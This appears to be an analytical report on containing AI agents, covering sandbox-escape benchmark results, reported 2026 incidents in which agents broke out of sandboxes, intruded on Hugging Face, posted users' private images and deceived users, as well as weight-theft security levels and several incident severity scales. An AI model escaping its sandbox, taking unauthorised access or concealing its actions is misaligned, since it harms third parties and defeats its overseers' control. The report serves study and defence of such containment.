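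Another gap is what an agent can learn about its surroundings. AISI asked an agent to explore a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal relays to language models. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, and built a detailed picture of part of AISI's cloud infrastructure. A strong network score would not have prevented this. The agent did not escape, but an agent that knows who is running it and on what systems has a better idea of where to look for weaknesses.

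### How often models escape

SandboxEscapeBench holds the sandbox's weaknesses fixed and measures how well a model can exploit them. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, released this container test in March 2026 with 18 scenarios. Each has one known weakness in the container, the software that manages it or the operating system underneath. To succeed, an agent has to read a file in the surrounding virtual machine, which had no known flaws and kept the test safe.

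Marchand and colleagues report that the nested design still needed repairs after models found four unplanned ways out during development. Two were due to default settings in the virtual machine layer. All four led only to the virtual machine, but they show that even experienced security researchers left gaps in a sandbox they were building specifically to be attacked.

An expert graded the scenarios from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others independently gave similar ratings. Each model got five attempts at each scenario, or 90 attempts in all. The results of the first tests depended heavily on difficulty:

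- **Grades 1 and 2** (six scenarios) involve configuration mistakes that a specialist could exploit in under half an hour. The overall figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in practically all of its 30 attempts.
- **Grade 3** (seven scenarios) requires specific knowledge or several steps. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, with a margin of error running from 26 to 56%.
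- **Grades 4 and 5** (five scenarios) require research or a deep understanding of the system. No model succeeded.

The researchers then tested several newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. The percentages for the newer models in this table are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming each model made all 90 attempts.

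| Model | Successful attempts | Tokens allowed per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 2.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 2.5 million |
| GPT-5.5 | about 64% | 100 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 66% | 100 million |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | about 67% | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 84% | 100 million |

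Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, including the five that none of the earlier models had solved. The paper reports 56% for Opus 4.5, which matches 10 of the 18 scenarios if that figure also counts scenarios solved at least once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model crashed the sandbox while attacking it and could do nothing more. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures because a crash in real use would end the agent's activity and attract attention. That seems fair, and the collapse of OpenAI's package service on July 4 did attract attention. But it means that Mythos Preview's figure reflects the model's clumsiness more than the difficulty of any scenario.

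The larger token allowance explains some of the improvement. In the first tests, each tenfold increase in tokens raised success by roughly the same amount. Many attempts cost only about a dollar each, so trying again is cheap. A sandbox that holds against a model on a small token budget may therefore fail against the same model on a larger one.

GPT-5.2 scored 27%, much lower than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in its training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness may also have contributed, since GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the outset and stopped working before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures. An operator who treats 27% as the limit of the model's ability could be relying on reluctance that a different prompt would remove.

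The benchmark also makes escape easier than it should be in a well-run system. The weaknesses are planted, nobody is watching for intrusions, and the agent knows it is supposed to get out. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out that every successful breakout in the first tests used a publicly known vulnerability, so up-to-date software and secure settings would have blocked them. OpenAI's agents went further in July by finding flaws that nobody had reported. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests, so models should be less able to do well by having seen the answers.

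A container alone is a weak boundary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises using at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions. Anthropic, in its guidance for developers, similarly rates the isolation of virtual machines as "excellent (with correct setup)" and that of containers as "setup dependent".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI based its redesign on the assumption that agents will sometimes take over a program, a service or a whole machine. High-risk or untrusted code written by a model must now run in a virtual machine sandbox, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the wider cluster of machines. Network gateways and firewalls should stop a compromised program from rewriting the rules that confine it.

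The network controls are probably the more important change, because the agents' containers already ran inside a virtual machine in July. Taking over that machine was not enough to get the agents online; they also needed the package service. OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services its agents can still reach, and it bars high-risk work from any direct or indirect internet access.

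As an exception, high-risk work may use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it. Other research work can get live web pages through this service, but only with case-by-case approval. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache, which was supposed to be read-only, to write to Hugging Face. The exception may be unavoidable, since some research can't be done without web pages, but it is the sort of permitted connection that caused trouble before. OpenAI should therefore test it harder than any other part of the new design.

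The taxonomy does not capture one of the main benefits of this redesign because it takes the highest score in each layer. Two independent network controls that each score 3 get the same 3 as one of them alone, even though the second greatly reduces the chance that the whole layer fails if it really does fail independently. This distinction is probably not essential in a scale for comparing products, but an operator needs it to decide whether a dangerous test is safe to run.

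OpenAI was still putting parts of the design in place when it published its report in August. It said that initial security assessments were under way and that it planned to have its own models attack its research environments regularly. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic checks that controls still work. If OpenAI carries out these attacks regularly, models about as capable as the ones it has to contain will test its containment, a test that neither a published score nor a fixed benchmark can provide.

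### Are there containment levels for more capable models?

No laboratory or public body appears to have published a scale that sets containment levels by capability for the environments where agents run, though this would be a natural approach. Under such a scale, a model able to do certain things could run only behind certain barriers.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* comes closest to defining levels of containment. It describes a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the host computer is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. AISI says that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need more secure sandboxes. It provides container-based tools for getting started and a virtual machine option for high-risk tests, but it leaves the choice of sandbox to senior staff and technical leads, case by case.

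Companies mostly grade containment by the type of work or the product and its users, rather than by capability. OpenAI applies stricter rules to work it considers high-risk or untrusted. Anthropic fits containment to each product and its users, so Claude Code and the chat service at claude.ai have different designs. The taxonomy's advice depends on how far the operator trusts the code, and untrusted code requires a virtual machine or something equally strong. According to TechRadar, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a four-stage scale from "Intern" to "Principal", but it grades how much an agent may do without a human. RAND, a research institute, has defined five security levels, but they are for protecting model weights against theft.

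All of these schemes could take capability into account, and the people applying them probably do. But if that is left to judgement, nothing forces anyone to reconsider when a better model arrives. AISI ran its July test with open internet access because it had accepted that risk with earlier models. A written rule tying internet access to a capability score would at least have made somebody review the decision.

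Such a rule would be difficult to write. Marchand and colleagues warn that token budgets, retries and running many attempts in parallel can push a system over a capability threshold, so the rule would have to cover how an operator runs a model as well as which model it is. It could say that a container may not be the only barrier around a system that has solved any grade 3 scenario in SandboxEscapeBench with the budget it will have in use. Under that rule, neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.5 could have run with only a container in March. The rule would also need regular revision, because once a model has saturated a benchmark, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

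### Would a well-built sandbox have prevented the incidents?

The Coder executive calls the July escape "a red herring" and argues that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* supports this view with the company's own experience. CrowdStrike uses seven independent layers of control and reports that none of its attacking agents has ever escaped. It believes its design would contain the kinds of behaviour seen in this year's documented escapes. CrowdStrike sells security products and advised OpenAI on its investigation, so it knows the subject well but is not neutral.

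How informative a record of no escapes is depends on the number and difficulty of the attempts. If the true escape rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a rate that high would be hard to rule out after 300 failures. At OpenAI, which ran tens of thousands of agents, 1% would mean hundreds of escapes. The record also applies only to the models that made the attempts.

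The claim about well-built sandboxes is clearly right for some of the incidents. Claude reached real companies from Irregular's environment because the machines were online by mistake, and a correctly closed network would have stopped it however capable it was. AISI's agents could not have approached an open-source maintainer without internet access either, although closing the network would have made AISI's test less realistic.

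OpenAI's case is harder. A package service with no live connection to the internet would have blocked the route that the agents used in July. This ordinary precaution would not have required knowing about the service's flaws. But OpenAI reconfigured the service in early July, using the best information it had, and agents found another flaw less than two days after it restarted. A team can build a sandbox well by every standard it knows and still be wrong about which parts an agent can defeat.

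The opposing view is that no fixed containment grade stays valid as models get stronger. This view resembles Ajeya Cotra's warning that relying only on secure test environments is a losing battle. SandboxEscapeBench seems to support it, since within a few months Mythos Preview had solved all the scenarios that no model could solve in the first tests. But the results show only that models have become better at exploiting planted weaknesses, not that they can escape a sandbox without planted ones.

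How quickly a grade goes out of date probably depends on the type of control. A filter with a strength of 2 is a program, and a better model is more likely to find a mistake in it. Kernel-enforced controls have the same problem to a lesser degree, because kernels have flaws too. But no agent, however skilled, can send anything through a network device that isn't there. It has to find another route, such as a flaw in the virtual machine or a person it can persuade to help. SandboxEscapeBench tests neither route, so its results don't show how well structural controls like a missing network device will hold.

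Agents are most useful when they have some access to other systems, but every connection an operator allows replaces structural protection with something weaker in that part of the sandbox. For those connections, a strength score should come with the name of the most capable model that has attacked the control, its budget and the number of attempts it made. If the operator wants to run a stronger model or allow a larger budget, the old score no longer applies and somebody has to repeat the test.

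## When does a leak of weights, access or outputs count as a breach?

A sandbox score describes how well the sandbox contains a running agent. A thief may be able to copy the model's weights without encountering the sandbox. An outsider who logs in to a restricted model doesn't encounter it either, nor does a user who persuades a model to write attack code. In each case the operator loses something even though the sandbox works as designed. Operators can undo much more of the loss in some cases than in others, so the point at which a leak becomes a breach also varies.

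### Weights: which attackers should the protection stop?

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
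| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

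The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Irregular is also the company whose test machines were online by mistake. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements for data centres. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, so even the highest level doesn't guarantee protection.

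A company's actual security level is that of its worst-protected copy of the weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects weights to be increasingly confined to data centres.

A theft of weights is a breach whatever the company's security level. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights from a company at SL3, the thief has the model, even though the company never claimed it could stop such an attacker. The level helps in judging the company's security after a theft. If a lone amateur stole the weights, that would mean the company had never been at SL3.

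The levels also assume human attackers. An agent that runs inside the company resembles an insider, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered in the hundreds and found flaws nobody had reported. A company that plans for one disloyal employee may therefore be unprepared for an attack like that.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommends security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) doesn't use RAND's levels. It requires adequate security before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical". Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, covered attacks by criminal groups and most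 insiders, but not by states or the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this standard. None of these documents appears to define how much of a model a thief must take before the company counts it as stolen.

### Complete, partial, encrypted and internal copies

A leak of a model's complete weights is easy to classify as a breach, and Meta's LLaMA is the standard example. In February 2023, Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta, because every approved researcher could hold a complete copy. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The breach happened when the first copy left the approved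 group, and takedown requests could not reverse it. No serious harm has been publicly traced to the leak, probably because the model was weak by later standards.

Partial copies are harder to classify. Two 2024 papers suggest that the share of the file a thief has taken is a poor guide to what the thief can do with it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models through ordinary paid queries, for less than $20. These were real weights, but nobody could run a model with them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues deleted layers from openly available models and briefly retrained what was left. Some models lost up to about half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed. Such tests are lenient, and the researchers could choose which layers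 to delete, which a thief might not be able to do. Still, a thief with much less than the whole file may have something close to a working model.

The time a theft takes therefore matters. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored in one byte each, and the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second. Copying all 8 trillion bits takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. If staff notice after three days, the thief has about a third of the weights. A thief who first compresses the weights to half a byte each, at some cost in quality, has about two thirds by then. Someone who has a third of the weights can also come back for the rest next year, so the company has to add up its losses from that model instead of judging each theft separately.

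The thief's other knowledge also matters. A thief who has both part of the weights and the developer's training methods could probably rebuild the missing part more cheaply than one who has only the partial weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can pass to a rival in a short conversation or through a glance at a screen. The report lists 44 ways of attacking this knowledge and proposes five more security levels.

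A partial copy should count as a breach once the holder could run the model, or something close to it, for not much more than it would cost to use a complete copy. Until then, the leak is a contained failure, though the company can't undo the loss. If the company doesn't know how much was taken, it should assume the thief has enough to run the model at that cost.

Theft of an encrypted copy of the weights is a contained failure only if the company has good evidence that nobody reached the key. The copy is useless without its key, but the company can't get the file back, so the encryption has to hold for as long as anyone might want the model. Rekeying, which OpenAI began after July, encrypts the stored weights again with a new key. This protects the copies the company still has, but a file stolen earlier will still open with the old key, so the company also has to destroy every copy of that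 key. If it kept the keys and the encrypted weights on the same network, one intruder may have taken both.

Copying weights from restricted storage to another machine within the company crosses a containment boundary, but the company can delete the copy if its records show everywhere the copy went. It is worse if an employee or an AI agent starts running the copy without the usual classifiers, monitors and shutdown tools. If the company's safety case assumes that every running copy has those controls, the breach occurs when an uncontrolled copy starts, even though no data has left the company.

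### Access: what does revocation restore?

A person can use a model's abilities through the developer's servers without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give only a limited number of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly since the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information stolen earlier from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where to find the model.

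Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. This is reassuring about the weights and the company's network, but it doesn't settle whether there was a breach. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, says that Anthropic's early-access programme managed the risk of misuse by restricting access. The core safety boundary was therefore the list of who could use the model, and that boundary failed on the first day, in a contractor's environment.

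The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but nothing in Anthropic's controls made sure of that.

Unauthorised access is a breach when the developer's reason for thinking the model safe to offer includes a limit on who can use it. If someone steals a password for a model that anyone can buy, the account's owner has a problem, but the case for releasing the model never depended on keeping that person out.

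Access is easier to contain than weights because the developer can revoke it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on June 12, to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, which shows that revocation can be fast and complete but can also cut off many people the order did not cover. The order could not have stopped anyone from using copies of the weights if they had already been in circulation.

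Revoking access prevents only future use. The group that used Mythos Preview would keep any software flaws it had found, any code the model had written, and anything it had learned about getting around the model's safeguards. With enough saved answers, an outsider can also train another model to imitate the original, and revoking access to the original doesn't affect the imitation. The damage therefore depends on how much people used the model. In two weeks, a few people using a chat window can extract far less than an automated account sending millions of requests.

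The developer should be able to measure that use, because every request passes through servers it controls or has approved. Detecting unauthorised use is harder, since a stranger with a contractor's access looks like a contractor. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company had not found the group on its own. Fortune's April 23 article still described the group as having access, so Anthropic had apparently not yet regained control by revoking it.

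### Outputs: how serious is a bypass?

The June order was about outputs. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The government responded as if to a major breach. Developers and the government had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, so it is hard to judge whether that response was proportionate.

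Counting every successful jailbreak as a breach would be unworkable. Two weeks after the order, the think tank CNAS (2026) argued that no model generalises perfectly, so attackers will always be able to exploit the line between blocked and permitted answers, though good defences can make attacks much harder. It proposed that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks centrally, assess the severity of each and adjust the response accordingly.

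In early July, when it put Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic published a draft scale for assessing severity. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes its purpose as helping companies and governments discuss the risk. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

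| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | They could get the same help elsewhere | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth: how many targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: the effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | The user needs a lot of skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
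| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but never lower. It can raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes worse when combined with another jailbreak, or has produced a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself.

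Anthropic describes the scale as a whole as roughly logarithmic. If each score is too, adding them makes sense, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and works on ten times as many targets would then be about a hundred times as serious. But if capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy and public it is. This seems right, since a universal method for extracting what any search engine provides gives attackers nothing new.

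A jailbreak's severity level can change over time, so a level given without a date may be too high or too low. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw at the time would have been serious, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives no capability gain and the level drops to zero. The score for discoverability tends to rise instead. A technique that a researcher reports in confidence scores zero on that factor, but gets the full score once somebody publishes it.

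Another problem is that the scale grades a weakness, not whether anyone has exploited it. If a researcher privately reports a CJS-4 jailbreak that nobody else has used, the developer has had a near miss. A CJS-2 jailbreak that criminals have used thousands of times may have done more damage. The developer therefore has to check its logs as well as the score to decide whether there has been a breach.

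Judging whether a jailbreak is a breach also requires knowing which answers the classifier was supposed to withhold. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It wants to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. It intends to allow "benign" work and much of the "low-risk dual use" category, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. But it also blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak that only recovers answers from this margin is a crossing but not a breach, because it gives an attacker nothing the filter was meant to withhold.

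For outputs, it is therefore reasonable to count a bypass as a breach when someone the developer has no reason to trust receives help of a kind the safeguards had to block, and could not easily have got equivalent help elsewhere. Assessing the alternatives takes time and expertise, and the developer has an interest in finding that the bypass added little capability. Until the gain has been assessed, ideally with outside reviewers, the developer should act as if it were high.

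Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. It excludes fraud that involves no hacking and does not address biological weapons, where one correct answer might matter more than breadth. Its questions would apply to other fields, but its weights for the answers probably would not.

### The user images that OpenAI's agents posted

Private data can leak through a model's outputs or actions without anyone tricking the model. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The disclosure was an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI's running account of what its agents have done to third parties. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the update, the vast majority of the data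 did not come from users. But OpenAI had found 53 instances in which images provided by ChatGPT users ended up on image-hosting sites.

Headlines generally reported this as 53 images, but Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that OpenAI did not specify whether an instance could involve several images. The number may also grow, because OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' earlier activity, working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face incident.

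The agents posted the images as unlisted links, which people would be unlikely to find without the address. OpenAI has had most of the images removed and is working on the rest. Its disclosure does not establish whether anyone viewed or copied them first.

Another safeguard partly worked. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, explains that OpenAI removes account details before training and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. As a result, OpenAI says it can't link the images to accounts. This protects the users but also prevents OpenAI from warning them, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports. A photograph can identify someone without a name attached, and OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people.

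Each time OpenAI's agents posted a user's image on a public website, it was a breach, though the harm may well have been small. The images came from people who had not opted out of training, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. Not opting out gives OpenAI at most permission to train on the images, not to publish them, and OpenAI itself called this "not an appropriate use of this data". The relevant boundary was therefore the edge of OpenAI's research environment, and every posting crossed it. If the users' privacy had relied only on anonymity, we would have to check each picture to decide whether posting it was a breach.

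Constantin also reports that agents reposted information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It was already public, so nobody lost any privacy, although the agents had again posted material where they shouldn't have. For data, whether an incident counts as a breach depends as much on what got out as on whether anything did.

### The leaks compared

The table lists blocked answers and private data separately because an operator has to judge them differently, even though both are outputs. The breach points are proposals based on the working definition of a core safety boundary, and a law may require a report earlier or later than these points.

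| Leak | Reversibility | Detectability | Point at which it becomes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None once a usable copy is outside; the company can delete an internal copy if it knows every location | Good for large, fast transfers, poor for slow ones or copies made by insiders; later use is invisible to the developer | Someone outside can run the model or cheaply rebuild it, or a copy runs inside without the required controls |
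| Access | High for future use, none for answers and knowledge already obtained | Good in principle because servers record requests, but a borrowed account looks legitimate | Someone outside the approved group can use a model whose safety case depends on that restriction |
| Outputs: blocked answers | The developer can often fix the bypass, but can't recall the answers | Moderate; logs contain the answers, but the classifier has by definition missed them | Someone untrusted receives help that the safeguards had to block and that is not easily available elsewhere |
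| Outputs: private data | Partial; hosts can remove files, but nobody can undo viewing or copying | Often poor; OpenAI found the images only in a later review | Non-public data reaches anyone whom its owner has not permitted to have it |

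## How do severity scales grade a failure, and what response does each grade trigger?

Anthropic's jailbreak scale grades a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers have proposed several scales for grading an event in which an agent got past a control, though none is an official standard. Some grade how the agent behaved, while others grade how drastic a response the event justifies or how much harm it did.

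### METR's scores for overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case on two axes defined in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user or choosing an approach because it was less likely to be caught.

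The overreach and deception axes each have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier, scoring overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

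METR collected 44 cases for its May 2026 risk report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number in late July. In 25 of the cases, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

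The count is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published documentation of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so Claude may be prominent among them only because Anthropic discloses more. Companies shared two more cases anonymously. The remaining 18 come from METR's own tests, in which METR found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting ones. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

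METR's scores depend on whether an agent knowingly overreached, which matters when comparing them with other scales. An agent that breaks into a real company because it sincerely thinks the company is part of an exercise should therefore score low. That is reasonable for judging the agent, but the score doesn't measure how serious the intrusion was for the company.

### Classes by the cost of containment

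Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades an incident by the response it would justify. He is concerned with catastrophes and defines loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. No response will help if regaining control is impossible, so his three classes apply only to the extremely costly cases.

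Each class has one set of responses for "adversarial" incidents, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, and another for "accidental" incidents. In accidental incidents, humans lose control for structural reasons, for example because many agents interact too fast for people to intervene.

| Class | Containment justified | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
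| 0 | Local measures, up to disrupting one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxing, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

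The two kinds of response also end differently. For an accident, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate steps that stay in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. If the operator relaxes containment before then, the danger returns to roughly its previous level.

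In a footnote, Gruetzemacher calls failures too small for any of these classes "sub-LOC" (LOC stands for loss of control). In these failures, oversight has weakened or partly failed, but there is still a straightforward way to regain full control. Most partial containment failures would be sub-LOC.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues designed a flowchart for deciding whether other countries need to get involved in an incident. The flowchart classifies an incident as "escalate" if it requires international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, or "discard" if it needs no international response.

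The third of Gomez and colleagues' eight criteria requires immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, if an AI system has helped with weapons of mass destruction, model weights have been exfiltrated, or the developer has lost control. They took the idea from public health, where countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

The paper tried the flowchart on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Two were alerts and three were discarded, among them an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed. The sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. The test still exposed gaps in existing rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, assesses incidents one at a time, so it can miss harm that is serious overall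 when no single case reaches the threshold. The flowchart's fourth criterion groups incidents that share a cause, which allowed it to escalate a wave of non-consensual deepfake images.

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria. They argue that assessors can rarely determine it in the first hours and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. METR's scale depends on what the agent knew, so it is more useful for a later investigation than for an emergency.

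The last column below shows how the criteria apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, which is not one of the ten test cases. It is based on what the companies and investigators have since published.

| Criterion | Question | Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, for example for military uses? | No |
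| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Probably yes, for loss of control |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, with the crossings at OpenAI in May and June |
| 5. Harm | Is there harm in a recognised category, and is it at least severe (level 4 of 5)? | Harm, but probably not severe |
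| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require international coordination? | Apparently not |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | None reported |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that affects others? | Yes, flaws in a commercial package service |

If OpenAI lost control in the sense of criterion 3, the result is "escalate". If it did not, the result is "alert", because the harm was not severe enough for escalation but the near miss revealed a wider weakness.

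"Escalate" is the more natural reading, because OpenAI did not direct the intrusion and for about nine days did not know about it, so could not have stopped it. But one of the test cases suggests that Gomez and colleagues may apply the criterion more narrowly. A coding agent, acting autonomously, had publicly targeted a software maintainer who rejected its work. They filed the case under loss of control but graded it only as an alert, perhaps because nobody had identified the agent's operator.

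The grade also depends on when somebody assigns it. In July, two companies each had half of the evidence. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not whose it was, which resembles the coding agent's case and might have produced an alert. OpenAI had the transcripts that would have shown the developer's loss of control, but nobody there had yet made the connection. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem, "detection asymmetry", in which developers can usually see a hazard that outsiders can't and have the least incentive to report it.

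### One intrusion, five grades

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by the severity and persistence of harm. The lowest of its three degrees, "Deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a warning scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. At Level 1, signs of loss of control have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign.

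| Scale | What it measures | Grade for the Hugging Face intrusion | Source of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The agents' conduct | Overreach high but below the top tier; deception lower | Worked out from METR's tier descriptions |
| Gruetzemacher | Cost of the containment it justifies | Sub-LOC, or Class 0 at most | Worked out from his definitions |
| Gomez and colleagues | Need for international escalation | Escalate if the developer lost control, otherwise alert | Worked out from the flowchart |
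| Apollo Research | Severity and persistence of harm | Deviation | Worked out from its definition |
| IST | Warning signs of loss of control | Level 2 | IST's own published grade |

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on August 6, gives a single Level 2 grade to the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's three cases and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) July incident. It gives two reasons: the incidents moved from test to production environments, and they all involved agents acquiring resources without authorisation. The first reason is debatable because, although Hugging Face's servers were in production, OpenAI's agents were taking a test the whole time. The second reason is sufficient by itself under the scale's definition, so Level 2 seems right. IST found AISI's incident the most concerning because it combined deception and manipulation with unauthorised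 access.

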